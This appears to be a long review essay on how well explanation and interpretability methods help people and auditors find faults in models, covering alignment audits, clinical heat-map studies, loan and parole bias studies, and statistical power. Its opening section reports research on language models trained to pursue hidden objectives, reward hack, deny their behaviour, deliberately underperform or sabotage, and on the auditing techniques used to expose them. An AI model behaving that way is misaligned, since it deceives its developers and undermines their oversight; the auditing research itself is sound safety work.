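Some hidden behaviours have no trigger word to find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue and conceal a hidden objective, reward hacking (earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted). According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model with auditing tools, and three found it. The techniques included having the model write the user's next message and having it continue plain text outside the chat format. This result doesn't show how much any one tool contributed, and Sheshadri and colleagues do not credit it to attributions.

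They contrast it with another 2025 exercise, in which Taylor and colleagues found that access to a model's inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Audits by people are hard to repeat because participants can't forget the answer once they have learned it. Researchers have therefore started using language models as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three such agents, including an investigator that uses chat and data analysis. Another, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered seven of ten behaviours that Anthropic had implanted in test models.

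AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor and submitted up to ten guesses after each investigation. Another language model then judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations per model with each set of tools.

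| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus a prompting technique that the auditor applies itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat plus writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat plus text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

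Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The same three techniques were nearly useless when the auditor had to come up with its own prompts. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the auditor never used it.

The tools that examine a model's internals were less useful than the best prompting techniques. They included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts that often have a recognisable meaning, and activation oracles, which describe activations in words. The tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents about the behaviour with the weaker training against confession, but made the auditor slightly worse with the stronger training. None of the 13 tool configurations scored the input words by their contribution to the output, so AuditBench doesn't test feature attribution.

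It does show how an auditor can fail to use good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing answers that fit only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder returned features related to the formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The autoencoder was more helpful with another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with prefilling and a helper model, a method that needs no access to the audited model's internals.

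Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and auditors were told to find it, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included benign models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Flipping a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behaviour, and the person had the agent's help throughout, so the result can't be credited to any one tool.

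### What attributions add to ten examples

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, did isolate the contribution of attributions. Their starting point is that an auditor can often learn a model's behaviour just by talking to it, in which case an impressive result with an interpretability tool may owe nothing to the tool. Let $D$ be a record of questions and answers, $V$ the model's own explanation of its answers, and $W$ the output of the tool. The auditor has to predict the model's answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. Zhong and colleagues prove that the best achievable accuracy with the tool exceeds the best achievable accuracy without it by at most

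$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool's output carries about the answer beyond what the auditor already knows. If the record and the explanation already reveal the rule, $I$ is zero and the tool can't help.

The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each model followed a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant fields, and some learned no explanation.

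An agent built from two language models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1, saw ten of the tested model's decisions, worked out a rule and predicted the tested model's other decisions. In the control condition, the same agent saw only the ten decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. RelP (relevance patching) is a method related to LRP.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation learned | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
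|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient for each field | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP score for each field | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When no truthful explanation was available from the model, attributions raised accuracy by about three to five percentage points, and the other internal tools added almost nothing. Attributions helped more when the agent had fewer examples. With only three decisions to learn from, RelP raised accuracy by about ten points. When a truthful explanation was available, asking the model worked best.

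A gain of a few points is modest, and knowing what kind of rule to look for helped about as much as the gradients, without any access to the model's internals. A simple program used the fact that the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. It scored 77.1% on the models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false ones.

The attributions were much better at showing which fields mattered. The researchers scored the agent's stated rules with F1, which drops when the agent omits a relevant field or names an irrelevant one. For models without explanations, RelP raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. For the hardest rules, which used four fields, F1 rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The agent often identified horsepower as relevant without finding the cut-off value. Participants in the fox experiment may have had a similar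 problem.

The gain may differ for people, because the agent received the scores as text and could compare ten of them at once rather than judging them by eye. The agent also only had to predict decisions, not recognise a fault. But poor use of the scores probably doesn't explain the small gain, because another AI agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variants of the procedure, and the best improved on RelP's accuracy by only one or two points.

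Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the scores in the car-buying task depended on the planted rule, using fields with two possible values. After controlling for the field and its value, whether the field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP scores and 19% in gradient scores. In Clark's watermark experiment, whether the logo had been a shortcut accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation. The figures from the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that attributions can reflect what a model has learned when the input is a short list of named fields, none of which stands out as a bright logo does in a photograph.

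## Clinicians and lay people given biased models with explanations

A doctor who sees a heat map is usually diagnosing a patient, and judging the model is at most a side task. In a December 2023 JAMA paper, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps protect clinicians in that position from a biased model. Other researchers have tested lay people on loan, exam and parole decisions, where the inputs are named facts about a person.

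### A model that mistook old age for pneumonia

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This request assumes that clinicians will disregard a prediction if they see a bad reason for it.

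Between April 2022 and January 2023, Jabbour's group surveyed hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants online in 13 US states. The 457 clinicians who completed at least one case read about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Clinicians separately judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause.

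The first two cases came without AI. The next six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from systematically biased ones. The ninth included a hypothetical colleague's opinion. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and a control group of 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs. Low density in those bones indicates old age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her group thought these maps were obvious and had expected participants to notice the model was behaving incorrectly.

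The table combines the published changes in accuracy with the absolute figures in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Accuracy is the share of correct assessments.

| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% (interval 68.3 to 77.8) | – |
| Standard model, no heat map | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
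| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, no heat map | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician who finished the survey made nine assessments with biased models, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra wrong answer per clinician. The Hospitalist reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, which means clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

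### What a difference of 2.3 points can rule out

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 percentage points better than those who didn't (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may therefore have helped a little, done nothing or done slight harm. A true benefit of five points would be worth having in a hospital and is compatible with the data, so the paper's conclusion that the maps did not mitigate the harm from the biased models is slightly too strong.

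However, the maps are very unlikely to have reversed the whole loss, since even a gain of 7.2 points would recover less than two thirds of the 11.3 points lost. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians with the maps were 4.9 points below the baseline, so they would have done better with no AI. The baseline cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected comparisons with them. This doesn't affect the comparison between maps and no maps, because both groups went through the same sequence.

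The maps were also associated with a 1.5-point gain for the standard model, so there is little evidence that they were especially useful when the model was biased.

Diagnostic accuracy doesn't show whether anyone noticed the highlighted bones. Some clinicians may not have looked closely at the maps. Others may have seen the bones and assumed that the map was imprecise, a reasonable guess since heat maps often mark irrelevant features in sound models. Someone could also distrust the prediction yet still be influenced by it. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so an odd map would not have suggested such bias to them.

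The participants were younger than average and took part through a web survey. They were the clinicians who decide on treatment, and other specialists might understand such maps better. But a bias this crude should be unusually easy to see. A model that relied partly on the lungs and partly on age would presumably produce a less suspicious map.

### Later evidence from medicine

None of the later studies discussed here repeats Jabbour's design, but several address parts of the same question. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, finds that clinicians generally rate heat maps favorably, but that the more rigorous studies show less benefit. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons made the correct diagnosis 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad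 maps. Of the decisions people changed because of an explanation, 31% changed for the worse. This study measured what maps add to useful AI advice, so it can't show whether the maps protect against a biased model.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of X-ray reading, participants' accuracy changed after they had seen both a heat map and the AI's yes-or-no decision. It rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. These figures combine the effects of the map and the decision, so they don't show whether the map reduced or increased the harm.

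Experience seems to offer some protection against incorrect advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments in which Xu and colleagues gave lay people and primary care physicians several kinds of explanation for skin diagnoses. The lay people showed more automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. But Jabbour's participants were also professionals, and their accuracy still fell by about ten points.

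Two thirds of them didn't know about AI bias, so simply telling people about it might help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) tested this with a biased AI and a made-up disease, and found that a warning reduced the bias people picked up from the AI. More general education may not be enough. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study by Qazi and colleagues in which AI literacy training did not eliminate automation bias among people diagnosing with a language model's help.

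### A loan model biased by sex

The results look better in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025). Its 818 participants, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, judged a model that used age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex to recommend loans. On test data, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

Each participant saw seven decisions with explanations. Three were about men, three were about women, and one was about a man and a woman who were identical in every other feature but received different answers. After each decision, participants answered questions about what the model had done and why, whether it was biased, and how much they trusted it.

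The first part of the study had 438 participants and compared six displays. All six showed the same contribution values and listed the features in the same order, with SHAP's order as the default. The differences in the table therefore reflect how each display presents its scores, and LIME's good result is not evidence that it calculates better scores. The figures are average totals, and a higher number means more of the quality named.

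| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The top four displays list each feature's contribution. Anchors gives a rule that is enough to determine the prediction. A ceteris-paribus profile plots how the output would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. Participants who saw these profiles perceived the least bias and trusted the model most, even though the profiles can directly show how changing only a person's sex would affect the output. They had to work out from the plots how much each feature mattered, and many evidently couldn't.

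People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). Perceived bias statistically accounted for almost all of this relationship, since understanding no longer predicted trust once the researchers controlled for perceived bias.

Three controlled experiments then tested cause and effect. They measured effect sizes with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A $d$ of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

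- Adding explicit values to the ceteris-paribus profiles raised comprehension ($d=0.68$) and perceived bias ($d=0.22$), and lowered trust ($d=-0.26$).
- Replacing the biased model with one constrained to treat the sexes and age groups alike lowered perceived bias ($d=-0.33$) and raised trust ($d=0.44$).
- Making the display of the biased model more complicated, instead of simpler, lowered perceived bias ($d=-0.27$) and raised trust ($d=0.20$), with almost no change in comprehension.

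The second experiment is the most useful for judging whether people can detect bias, because it includes a fair model. The effect is real but modest. If the scores followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.33 would mean that a random participant who saw the biased model perceived more bias than a random participant who saw the fair model about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The measure of perceived bias is also rather imprecise. It counts disagreement with the statement that the model uses all the features it should, so someone who only thought a lender should consider credit history would add to the score. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that seeing sex among the features may have primed people to suspect discrimination, and some participants thought even the fair model was discriminatory because it listed sex and age.

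Whether participants agreed with the outcome mattered far more than the display. They trusted the model much more ($d=1.26$) and perceived less bias ($d=-0.98$) when they expected it to give them a loan or thought it would be right to refuse them. The researchers didn't control this experimentally, so trusting the model may partly have led participants to agree with the outcome. But if agreeing with a decision makes people less inclined to question the model, something similar could have happened to the clinicians, since pneumonia is a plausible diagnosis for an 80-year-old who is struggling to breathe.

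### Accurate information that hides the bias

Extra information can also make bias harder to notice. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time.

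Participants judged whether each of eight candidates would pass, after seeing the candidate's profile and the model's prediction. A baseline group of 28 saw little else. A second group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third group of 28 saw those statistics, profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. The information was all correct, but the researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed the model's reliance on race and gender.

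The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two, and rated their trust at 25.3 on average, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups with more information. Nobody in any group described the model's rule correctly.

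The higher agreement isn't necessarily a sign of misplaced trust. The similar candidates were shown with their real exam results, and most candidates pass, so seeing these results may have led people to predict a pass more often whatever they thought of the model. The trust ratings are better evidence for the researchers' claim. The fairness ratings are weaker evidence because the groups' answers differed significantly on only one of four questions, the one about race ($p=0.035$), and one result at that level is not very surprising among four tests.

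Correll and colleagues did not test attributions or a fair model, so their study can't show whether a bar labelled "race" in an attribution chart would have exposed the bias. It does show that a long, accurate display can increase trust in a discriminatory model. A heat map over an X-ray might have a similar effect if it looks technical and nobody studies it.

### A chart designed to show bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart designed specifically to reveal bias. The chart shows how strongly an AI favours one ethnic group and how much each feature contributes to that bias. Forty-eight Americans, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to candidates from a data set in which the researchers had made criminal histories independent of race and sex. Each participant made decisions alone,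 with an AI's recommendation, and with both a recommendation and the chart.

The researchers measured bias in the participants' own decisions, for example the gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates. The study used no biased AI. The researchers balanced the recommendations across groups and outcomes, and generated the charts from random numbers. The average gap between Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points without AI to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts. For men and women it fell from 24.5 to 17.2 and 11.0. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

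The number of decisions rose at the same time, from 8 to 16 to 32. With only eight decisions, a participant judges four candidates from each group, so one lucky guess raises accuracy for that group by 25 points. An unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap between the groups of about 27 points after 8 decisions, 19 after 16 and 14 after 32. Chance alone would produce most of the reported improvement. Daish and colleagues write that they simulated this effect before the study and found it non-significant, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

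Another reported benefit has a similar problem. The share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the charts. But half of the candidates went on to reoffend, so anyone whose overall accuracy is above 50% must also be right in more than half of their refusals. An average of 45% is therefore odd alongside an accuracy of 60%, and may also come from averaging over very few decisions.

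The charts conveyed some information, since participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. But participants followed the AI's advice about as often with the charts (56.6%) as without them (58.9%), and found the system harder to use with them. The most important comparison here would be between recommendations shown with a high-bias chart and those shown with a low-bias one, but the main tests compare only the three conditions.

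### Why the results differ

A named column makes the last step much easier. A loan applicant who sees a long bar beside the word "sex" can suspect discrimination without knowing anything about machine learning. Jabbour's clinicians had to recognise that the map marked bones, connect bone density with age and then conclude that the model's pneumonia score was an estimate of age. But a name by itself isn't enough. The bar exam profiles included race and gender, and most participants didn't report a problem because nothing in the display connected those facts with the prediction. A name can also cause false alarms, as it did with the fair loan model.

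A display built to reveal bias makes the task easier still, but someone must first decide which groups to compare and measure the bias. A judge could learn from the parole chart only about biases that its designers had looked for.

The loan study also asked participants about discrimination after every decision, which hinted that they should look for it. In the husky and border experiments, the whole task was to work out what an image model relied on. A clinician diagnosing a patient has less reason to examine the model. Lower trust on a rating scale counts as a success in the loan study, but a clinician who distrusts the model must still reject its advice and reach the right diagnosis from the other evidence.

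These studies differ in all these respects at once, so they can't show which difference matters most. A further study could test this by giving clinicians the same age-based model with a bar labelled "age" instead of a map of the bones. If their accuracy recovered, the main difficulty would be reading the map, but if it didn't, better labels would not be enough to protect patients.

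## Telling an uninformative explanation from one that people cannot use

When someone fails to find a planted bug with a heat map, the scores may not contain the answer, or the display may hide it, for example if it lies in small differences in the order of the pixels. The answer may also be visible to anyone who knows how to read the map, as it perhaps was to the clinicians who saw an age-biased model's maps highlight bones. A new attribution method would help only if the scores lack the answer. Otherwise people need a better display or training.

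A person can also read a map correctly and still reject it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that someone who expects a map to highlight the object may call it bad when it correctly highlights a shortcut. This is a particular problem for studies that ask people to rate maps.

### A program in place of the participant

One way to find out whether the answer is in the scores is to give them to a program that can learn from examples. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call such tests SimEvals. They work in three steps:

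1. The researchers generate many examples of what a participant would see, each with the correct answer to the task question. If the question is whether a model's training data contain a bug, they must train many models, about half of them on corrupted data.
2. They train a program, in this case a neural network, to predict the answer from that material. They train a separate program for each kind of explanation, and one that gets no explanation as a control.
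3. They test each program on new examples.

If a program fails, people who see the same material are unlikely to succeed, so researchers can drop that explanation before running an experiment with people. If the program succeeds, the material contains the answer, but people may still be unable to find it.

Chen's group tried this on three tasks. In forward simulation, the reader predicts a model's output from a person's census data. The human results for this task came from an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal. In the counterfactual task, the reader judges whether a model would predict a higher price for a piece of furniture if it were longer. In the missing-values task, the researchers replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, and the reader judges whether an income model's training data had this fault.

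For the last two tasks, the researchers recruited 20 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for each display. Participants practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GAM is a generalized additive model, whose curves serve as the explanation.

| Task | Display | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100 | 81.9 |
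| Forward simulation | Anchors | 93.7 | 75.8 |
| Forward simulation | No explanation | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| Counterfactual | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| Counterfactual | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| Counterfactual | No explanation | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| Missing values | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| Missing values | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| Missing values | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| Missing values | Prediction only | 67.3 | 40.7 |

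When one explanation gave the program a large advantage, it also helped people more. LIME was significantly better than the other displays for the furniture, while SHAP and GAM were significantly better than LIME for the missing values. The simulation predicted this reversal, which is encouraging, but three tasks are limited evidence that it can be trusted on others.

### Why SHAP failed on the furniture

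The furniture task shows how an explanation can lack the answer. The researchers generated prices from the height $h$ and length $l$ of each item:

$$\text{price}=30\pm\bigl[(h-h^*)^2-(l-l^*)^2\bigr]$$

Each item had its own values of $h^*$ and $l^*$ and its own sign. With a plus sign, the price is highest at length $l^*$. Suppose two items have the same height, but one is slightly below $l^*$ in length and the other is above it by the same amount. Length contributes equally to both prices, so the two items get the same SHAP score. But lengthening the shorter item raises its price, while lengthening the longer one lowers it. No chart or training could help people get the answer from that score. The sign of the length slope in LIME's linear model does give the answer.

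The shortfall with LIME needs a different explanation, because the program scored 92.9% after only four training examples, while participants averaged 69.4% after 15. Participants' results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points, and Chen and colleagues believe that many of them learned to use LIME's scores while others didn't.

The instructions may have contributed. In a pilot study, the researchers explained that a positive score means a measurement contributes to a high price, and several participants concluded that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more. That reading is wrong for SHAP but correct for a LIME slope. The researchers then shortened the explanation so that participants would have to learn from feedback. Real users could be told how to read the scores, so 69.4% may underestimate how useful LIME's scores are for this question.

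The missing-values task is harder to interpret. SHAP gave the program all the information it needed, while people were right only two thirds of the time. But the program could learn from up to 1,000 examples and people saw only 15, so more practice might have closed part of the gap.

### When the program is the wrong judge

A program can also fail at a task that people can do. Chen's group replaced the neural network with a program based on decision trees. With LIME, it scored 48% on the furniture after 16 examples, well below the people who had practised on 15, but 99.6% after 64. A low score therefore counts against an explanation only if the program is suitable and has had enough examples. Casper's group similarly found that CLIP recognised synthesised triggers less reliably than people did.

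In the one test that used heat maps, Chen's group recreated the wrong-label bug from Adebayo's 2020 study by randomising the labels before training. A program given the photographs and the model's predictions detected the bug more than 95% of the time, but with heat maps instead of predictions it was right 50% to 65% of the time. The researchers tried several network designs without much improvement. A better program might still find useful information in the maps, but the result supports the earlier finding that people recognised this bug from the predictions.

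Newer simulations use language models, which need no training on the task. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) reports that they reproduced most of one user study's conclusions about counterfactual and causal explanations, although results varied between models. *ConSim* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 to compare concept-based explanations, and cautions that such simulations do not replace studies with people. When a language model fails, the explanation may be uninformative, or the model may have misread the display much as a person would.

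### How much an explanation could add

An explanation may contain the answer and still add nothing, because people already know it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate this case from the others by comparing people with an ideal reader who knows how the evidence relates to the truth and always makes the best choice. Let $s$ be the true state, $a$ the reader's action and $u(a,s)$ the resulting score, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An ideal reader who sees the evidence $V$ achieves on average

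$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{V}\Bigl[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V\bigr]\Bigr].$$

With no evidence about the individual case, the best possible score is $R_\varnothing$. The framework then defines three quantities:

- The theoretic value, $R_X-R_\varnothing$, is the most that anyone could gain from the features $X$ of the case.
- The human-complementary value, $R_X-R_{A^H}$, is the part of that gain still missing from people's unaided decisions $A^H$.
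- The behavioural value is the average score of people with the explanation minus that of people without it.

Suppose half of a set of hotel reviews are fake, an ideal reader would classify 90% of the reviews correctly, and the best use of people's unaided judgments gives 60% accuracy. The theoretic value is 40 points (90 minus 50), and the human-complementary value is 30 points (90 minus 60). If an explanation raises people's accuracy from 60% to 65%, they have gained 5 of those 30 points.

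The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation, because a program calculates the explanation from the features and the prediction, and an ideal reader who has both learns nothing new from it. On this view, an explanation helps people because they cannot extract everything from the features themselves. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate what the ideal reader could gain from the explanation $Z$ alone, $R_Z-R_\varnothing$, and what $Z$ would add to people's own decisions, $R_{A^H\cup Z}-R_{A^H}$.

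This last quantity measures overlap with what people already know, which SimEvals leave out. SimEvals can also undervalue information that is the same for every case, such as a statement of the model's overall accuracy. That statement could not help a program tell the cases apart, but it may help a person decide when to rely on their own judgment.

### Two earlier studies and a simulated audit

Guo's group used these quantities to re-analyse two published experiments. In one, people looked for fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Heat maps of the important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11).

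But heat maps that highlighted random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, so it is unclear whether the choice of highlighted words mattered. Most of the benefit apparently came from some other effect of the display, perhaps making people more willing to follow the AI. Comparing the real maps only with no maps would have made the attributions seem responsible for all 10 points.

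In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Some were informative on their own, and one had about half of the theoretic value for the book reviews. But with one exception, they added almost no information to people's own decisions, as one might expect when the task is to recognise praise. Better charts or more training would therefore not have helped. Guo and colleagues argue that their analysis would have predicted this result, though they did it after the experiment.

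They also applied the framework to a simplified audit. They trained two language models, one on toxic comments and one on other comments, and asked a reader which kind of model had produced a piece of text. The explanations described the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder. They estimated that three features were enough to bring an ideal reader within 4% of the theoretic value, and that more features added nothing. The actual reader gained nothing from one or two features, 2 points from three and 4 points from five.

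These figures suggest that the explanations contained much more information than the reader used. But the reader was another language model, Qwen3-14B, so the example doesn't show what people would do.

The estimated ceiling is also questionable for bug-finding. The argument that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader assumes a fixed model, but in an audit the reader is trying to find out which model produced the output. Two networks can give the same answer for the same photograph and still have different heat maps, so a map can contain evidence that the photograph and the answer lack. The ceiling should therefore be the best score achievable with the explanation.

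### Automatic scores and nearest neighbours

Researchers often choose an attribution method by an automatic score instead of testing it with people. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) examined whether such scores predict how well people do with a method. The 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the AI's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right.

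Some participants saw only this. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the pixels that best support the label), or a map of the most prominent object made without using the classifier. Another group saw the three training images of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the photograph. The researchers had dropped the gradient method, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study in which their maps looked too noisy to be useful. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

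| Display | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM. If the AI calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, photographs of real lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacks. A heat map marks the bird whether or not the label is right. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone. The neighbours often belonged to a breed that looked almost identical, which made a wrong label seem right.

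A third of the photographs behind these averages had correct labels, a third had ordinary mistakes, and the researchers had altered the rest to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on the dogs. When the researchers reweighted the results for unaltered dog photographs to match their natural frequencies, the nearest neighbours scored highest, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for the AI alone. So the ranking of the displays depended on how often the AI was wrong and what kinds of mistakes it made.

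The automatic scores measured how well each map matched a box that people had drawn around the object. Their correlation with people's accuracy was highest, at 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and ranged from −0.12 to 0.07 elsewhere. The true correlations are probably stronger, because only about two people judged each photograph with each display. If people's true accuracy averaged 80% and varied across photographs with a standard deviation of 15 points, noise from so few answers would roughly halve any correlation. Even if doubled, most of these correlations would be close to zero.

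Such scores are even worse for finding spurious features, because they are higher for maps that mark the object. A map that correctly marks a watermark in the corner therefore gets a low score. Scores based on removing or restoring pixels avoid this problem, but Fel found that three of them were also poor predictors of which methods would help people.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet comparison with 11 experts. The six with nearest neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five with Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. Nguyen and colleagues call the difference significant, but the 95% interval calculated from their published standard deviations runs from about −2 to 19 points. The experts, like the lay participants, did better with nearest neighbours, but their results don't add much certainty.

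### What a null result rules out

Explanations often make no measurable difference. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions. Such a result may mean that the explanations didn't help, or that the experiments were too small to detect a benefit.

Suppose people give 100 independent answers to yes-or-no questions and get 52% right, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error is

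$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times0.48}{100}}\approx 0.05,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 62%. The result rules out a display that makes people right 80% of the time. It is compatible with one that raises accuracy to 60%, which could be worth having if a missed fault is expensive. In fact, an experiment of this size would fail to detect a true accuracy of 60% about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers need about 200 independent answers, and for a true accuracy of 55% about 780. A comparison with a control group takes more. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% requires nearly 400 answers in each group.

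Answers from the same person are rarely independent, because someone who has understood the display tends to get most questions right. The 20 people who used LIME on the furniture gave 300 test answers. If these had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 5 points either side of the average. It was actually 12.4 points either side because participants differed so much, which is about as precise as 53 independent answers would have been. Recruiting more people would have narrowed the interval far more than asking each person more questions.

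It is also safer to compare results with an experiment's own control group than with the theoretical chance level. On the missing-values task, people who saw only the model's predictions got 40.7% right, with an interval that excludes the 50% expected by chance, so something about the questions evidently misled them. SHAP's benefit is 27 points over this group, though it looks like only 17 when compared with chance.

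*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies of explanations. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, the calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

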